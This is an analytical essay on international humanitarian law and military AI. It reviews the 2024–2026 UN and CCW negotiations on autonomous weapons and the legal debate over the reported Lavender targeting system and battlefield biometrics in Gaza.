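The same disagreement had a different result in the United Nations General Assembly, which decides by vote. Its resolutions show how many governments want new rules, though they do not bind states to give up weapons. On 2 December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions (Perrin, 2025, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law*). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution mentioned a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and set up informal consultations in New York in 2025.

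The UN General Assembly later went further. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted that December, called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on them to proceed to negotiations. According to 日本時事新聞, the United States, Israel, Russia, North Korea and Belarus opposed the text, and China abstained.

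Support therefore hardly changed as the demand grew stronger, but the opposition now included the United States, which had not voted against the 2024 resolution. Maas had warned that new capabilities could change states' incentives, and the US Department of Defense set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. This at most suggests that new capabilities influenced the US vote, since the change of government in January 2025 and the stronger demands of the 2026 resolution could also explain it.

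Support for negotiations was also growing in Geneva. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later there were over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Halfway through the November conference, a Stop Killer Robots campaign page, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, put support for binding rules at 98 states. This support was not enough because the CCW decides by consensus.

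### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

Governments came to the conference with very different ideas about what the expert group should do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted it to draft a new protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States proposed a non-binding document and a five-year mandate. The table compares these proposals with the old mandate and the one the conference adopted.

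| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 mandate | Elements of an instrument, legal nature open | Review Conference in 2026 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First edition by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
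| Adopted in 2026 | An instrument, legal nature open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding document more easily than a treaty as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Maas's worry about rules that date quickly gives some support to the argument about revision, since amending a treaty is slow. But a government can also abandon a non-binding document just as easily.

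The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc cites reports by Politico and NPR that Russia objected to the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, forcing the talks to continue informally (*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

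The fullest account of the last night is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, a non-governmental organisation that attends CCW meetings. It describes how the states that wanted a treaty retreated from a proposed "framework protocol" to a protocol, and then to an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

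Accounts of who was responsible emphasize different countries. Løvold blames Russia for the final wording, and both Russia and the United States for weakening the text throughout the week. According to Stanciuc, two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, along with the United States. A Swissinfo report that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* also lists the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate. The conference's final document names no objectors, so these accounts rest mostly on what diplomats told reporters.

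The decision asks the group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its legal nature. 日本時事新聞 gives the main terms:

- The instrument is to set out the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to lethal autonomous weapons, and how states should implement them.
- The group will examine how existing IHL applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing.
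- It will recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.
- It will meet in Geneva for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and must adopt its report by consensus.
- The mandate runs for two years and ends with a report to the parties' annual meeting in 2028.

Stanciuc, citing Politico, writes that the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The other two detailed accounts refer to a possible "binding protocol", so the decision seems to raise the possibility without committing anyone to it.

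The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both views have some merit. The group must now write an instrument, whereas before it only had to formulate elements for one, but the argument about binding force will return in 2028 under the same consensus rule.

The outcome supports only part of the special issue's diagnosis. The Geneva text still leaves out most of the networked software that worried Van Rompaey and Maas. But the fixation on autonomy did not stop the group from agreeing on a description of the weapons, and the November conference broke down over whether new rules should be legally binding. A better concept of military networks would not have changed Russia's position on the word "negotiate". There is also no sign that the special issue shaped the talks. The CCW's 2025 report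 does not cite the journal, and neither do the draft and the General Assembly resolution of December 2025, though such texts seldom cite scholarship.

Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Such a treaty would avoid the veto but bind only the states that joined. The same is true of the CCW's protocols, and the one on blinding lasers had 111 parties by May 2026. 日本時事新聞 points out that a treaty without Russia, China, North Korea and the United States would restrict Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Supporters have to choose between a stricter rule for the states willing to join and a weaker one that the main military powers might accept.

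## AI that recommends targets: the 2025 articles on Lavender and biometrics

In 2026 the expert group adopted a description of autonomous weapons that leaves out software that proposes targets for a person to approve. JIHLS covered such software in its last issue of 2025, in a symposium on biometrics, the automated recognition of people by their bodies or behaviour. Emelie Andersin's article examines Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence officers reportedly used to find suspected militants in Gaza. Anna Rosalie Greipl's article is about people whose bodies biometric systems measure inaccurately. Both articles began as papers for a conference in Tallinn in May 2024, according to the Lieber Institute's *Military Use of Biometrics Series* (2025).

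### What a person's approval is worth

An AI decision-support system may propose targets, estimate the civilian harm from a strike or suggest a course of action. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, distinguishes it from an autonomous weapon because a human operator, by definition, makes the final decision. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, decision-support systems belong at level two or three, where a person chooses among suggested targets or approves a single one.

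In practice the approval may be a weak check. Software can recommend targets much faster than people can investigate them, so each case gets less time as the queue grows. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, cites research showing that time pressure increases automation bias. Doctors reading mammograms, for instance, have made wrong diagnoses after following a computer's suggestion. People also tend to prefer acting to waiting, even when they lack information. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets can also make reviews hasty.

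Even an officer who has time to check a recommendation may not be able to see what it is based on. If a program gives a man a score of 83 out of 100, the officer cannot tell from the number whether it reflects meetings with a commander or the purchase of a second-hand phone. Armed forces rarely disclose their training data, and users often cannot explain a particular output. Andersin points out that investigators may also be unable to trace how the output was produced, which would hamper a war crimes inquiry.

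### The Lavender reports and the military's reply

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that began in October 2023. They described a program that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target.

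At its peak the program marked 37,000 people, according to a senior officer whom the investigation calls B. The number changed with the threshold, which officers lowered on days when they ran short of targets. The investigation gives 37,000 as a maximum, though Andersin writes of "at least" 37,000 recommendations.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that Lavender had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas. The army then approved its large-scale use. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man came home, and the air force often bombed the house with his family inside. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

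The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using any AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. In a longer explanation (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026, it adds that nobody may designate a person as a target solely because they appear in the database. It says an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after assessing the proportionality of the particular attack.

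Some of the contradiction may arise because the military mostly sets out what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did during a few frantic weeks. However, in a 2023 lecture, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranked the results. That is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it uses AI for such predictions. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concludes that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Andersin and Wolf both treat the details of the Lavender reports as unproven and examine how the law would apply if they were true.

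### What a ten per cent error rate means

Andersin calculates that 3,700 people were unlawfully targeted, based on ten per cent of the 37,000 people on the list being wrongly marked and on the assumption that the army attacked everyone on it. The army probably did not, since one officer said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. The figure is therefore an estimate of wrong entries, not deaths. It also excludes relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on real militants.

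Even the number of wrong entries is uncertain. If the army checked 300 people, sampling error alone would put the true error rate between about 6.6 and 13.4 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), or 2,400 to 5,000 people. Lowering the threshold would probably raise the rate, because it adds people identified with lower confidence. If the sample came from a stricter list of 20,000 people, 2,000 of them listed wrongly, and 30 per cent of the next 17,000 were also listed wrongly, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong entries, or 19 per cent.

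It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. The investigation describes the test as one of "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's civil government. A police officer or a rescue worker could be affiliated with Hamas and still be a civilian. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the share of civilians on the list was higher than the error rate.

A wrong entry does not prove that an attack was illegal, either. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, given what they know at the time, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. It sets no percentage at which doubt begins. But officers who knew that about one entry in ten was wrong had good reason to look further, and the work was not hopelessly large. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If each name took an hour, 100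 analysts could finish in about 46 eight-hour days. That would be slow in a war, and some of the information would be out of date by the end, but the army could have started with the people it meant to attack first.

### Andersin on faces, status and precautions

Andersin pays particular attention to decision-support systems that use facial recognition. Israeli forces have reportedly scanned faces at checkpoints in Gaza, though she does not establish that the results go into Lavender. Facial recognition compares an image with stored faces and estimates the probability that the image and a stored face show the same person. The user sets how high that probability must be to count as a match. Raising this threshold reduces false matches but misses more wanted people.

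Under the rule of distinction, a correct match does not establish that a man may be attacked. It can show that the army has listed him as a fighter, but not whether he has since left the group, surrendered or been too badly wounded to fight. Civilians who take up arms lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation. Andersin doubts that software can make this judgement from patterns in data, because a correlation may not show what a person is doing or why. She concludes that people must assess legal status themselves after the software has suggested an identity.

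Bad light, dust and people looking away from the camera make false matches likely in a crowded war zone. In one of Andersin's examples, a system with a false-match rate of 0.1 per cent scans 200,000 people, so it would wrongly identify 200 of them (the article mistakenly gives 2,000). If the crowd also contained 100 wanted fighters and the system found them all, two-thirds of its matches would still be wrong.

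Andersin reports an argument that armed forces with facial recognition may be obliged to use it, because the duty to verify targets requires them to do everything feasible. The argument is fairly strong when other intelligence has already identified the target and the system makes a single comparison to confirm his identity. It is much weaker when the system searches a whole crowd, because each comparison adds a small chance of error. Andersin likewise finds the technology more useful against known individuals than in major combat or densely populated areas.

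She objects to the reported 20-second review because it checked a target's sex but not his legal status, so a man wrongly marked as a target would always pass. The law sets no minimum time for review, but she argues that it must be long enough for a real assessment of the evidence. Commanders also need enough technical knowledge to understand how a system fails.

Andersin argues that the duty to take precautions begins before anyone proposes an attack. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, a wider term than attacks. She suggests that this may oblige developers to use training data that represent the local population, and armed forces to keep checking the data and labels during a war. She cites a 2021 report which found that the Israeli military lacked data to teach its algorithms what was *not* a target. Her reading is plausible, but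 she accepts that the law is unsettled on how constant care applies to decision support.

Andersin does not conclude that such systems are unlawful in themselves, but she argues that to use them lawfully, armed forces may have to limit them to certain tasks, restrict them where many civilians are present and slow decisions down. She also wants governments to disclose how they use them. Armies buy the software partly for its speed, so they are unlikely to slow down without orders. In her later Lieber Institute post, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she writes that if the reports are correct, it was unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths were foreseeable.

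### Greipl on bodies that do not fit

Greipl questions the premise that the body provides objective proof of identity. Her summary of the JIHLS article for the Lieber Institute, *The Body Does Not Lie, or Does It?*, explains how designers build a "normal" body into their equipment. Hand scanners are designed for palms of a certain size, cameras for people of typical height, and voice recognition for unimpeded speech. The training data mostly leave out unusual bodies. As a result, the systems fail more often for children, women, people of colour, older people and people with disabilities.

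If a scanner gives an ambiguous reading of an autistic civilian's behaviour, a soldier might treat that person as a threat. Someone with a facial deformity might miss out on aid or a warning because a system cannot register their face. These cases are hypothetical, but war makes such failures more likely because it injures people, leaving more of them with faces and limbs that no longer match the stored data.

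As remedies, Greipl proposes that developers work with disabled people from the beginning, record disability, age and gender in their data, and let a system fall back on voice or gait when a face gives a poor match. She also proposes that soldiers practise responding to uncertain readings. She thinks biometrics designed this way could help protect civilians, for example by identifying people who need a different kind of warning.

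Someone would have to collect a representative set of faces from Gaza, and Andersin argues in her later post that forced scans at checkpoints may violate the Fourth Geneva Convention's ban on coercing civilians to obtain information. This is also a problem for her own call for representative training data. Greipl acknowledges the risks to privacy but would manage them through continuing oversight. *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (2026) also treats human rights law as applicable, while Andersin's article deliberately leaves it aside.

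### Earlier checks and the weighing of harm

Wolf agrees with Andersin that human review is essential, but thinks lawyers have focused too much on the person at the end of the process. He divides target verification into stages, from deciding which groups are lawful targets to locating a particular person, and argues that precautions must apply at every stage. The table applies this approach, with illustrative precautions, to faults that +972 Magazine's sources described.

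| Stage | Reported fault | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who is a lawful target | Officers sometimes defined "Hamas operative" broadly enough to include police and civil defence workers | Have lawyers approve the definition and every change to it |
| Choosing the features | Using a phone that had once belonged to a militant could lead Lavender to mark a civilian | Require independent evidence besides phone data |
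| Classifying people | Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | Measure the error rate again before using a new threshold |
| Identifying and locating the target | A militant had given his phone to a relative | Confirm who has the phone just before the strike |

B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of the last kind. Spending longer reviewing the score would not have caught them, so Wolf's approach adds something to Andersin's emphasis on review time. But earlier checks depend on someone having the authority to stop using a system that fails them.

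Andersin argues that no fixed number of civilian deaths can replace a commander's judgement of proportionality, because the permissible harm depends on the military advantage of each attack. She cites a 2020 study in which legal and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable loss of civilian life. Their disagreement counts against the reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant, but it also shows how little guidance the proportionality rule gives a commander.

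Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* that attackers must exhaust precautions before and during the proportionality assessment. For Lavender, this means asking whether the army could have attacked a man away from his family before asking how many relatives' deaths would be excessive. Officers told +972 Magazine that they chose to attack homes partly because homes were easier to find.

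Attackers with decision-support software may also be legally expected to foresee more harm. Geairon (2026), in *Deciding under algorithms*, argues that such software leaves the rules unchanged but affects which harm counts as foreseeable, including indirect harm from damage to infrastructure. If a program can predict that bombing a power station will stop a city's water pumps, a commander who has it can hardly claim that the water shortage was unforeseeable.

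In 2021 Simon McKenzie and Eve Massingham examined in JIHLS the defender's duty to protect civilians from military operations, including automated ones, against digital infrastructure. Additional Protocol I requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives apart from civilians and to protect civilians under their control against the dangers of military operations. An army might, for example, keep its command network off servers that also hold hospital records. Automation makes this separation more important, because code that spreads by itself may damage the records before anyone notices they are there. But separation is expensive where armed forces rely on commercial networks. The Israeli military accuses Hamas of a physical version of the same failure, placing fighters and weapons among civilians. Even where that is true, the Protocol still requires the attacker to take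 precautions.

### Whether rules on autonomous weapons would apply

The existing rules on targeting apply to an officer whether they use Lavender or a paper map. New rules on autonomous weapons, the subject of the expert group's November 2026 mandate, probably would not cover Lavender, because the system as reported cannot attack anything; officers approved the targets and aircrews dropped the bombs.

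The case would be harder if an army connected similar software to a drone that could fire by itself, but ordered an officer to approve every strike. The drone would have the capability that the Geneva description requires, but the description also excludes attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing. Governments would have to decide whether an officer who spends 20 seconds on a target and then presses a button has made that choice.

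Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, because decision-support systems already help identify, select and nominate targets. SIPRI (2025) considers how such systems fit into international talks, which now cover military AI in general as well as autonomous weapons. Those wider talks may be the easier place to start, since adding all decision support to the CCW negotiations would give governments another reason to disagree. A rule could cover only software that nominates people or objects for attack, which would leave out weather forecasts and supply planning. Without such a rule, a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could encourage armies to keep a person who approves targets in name only, because that would be an easy way to take a system outside the treaty.
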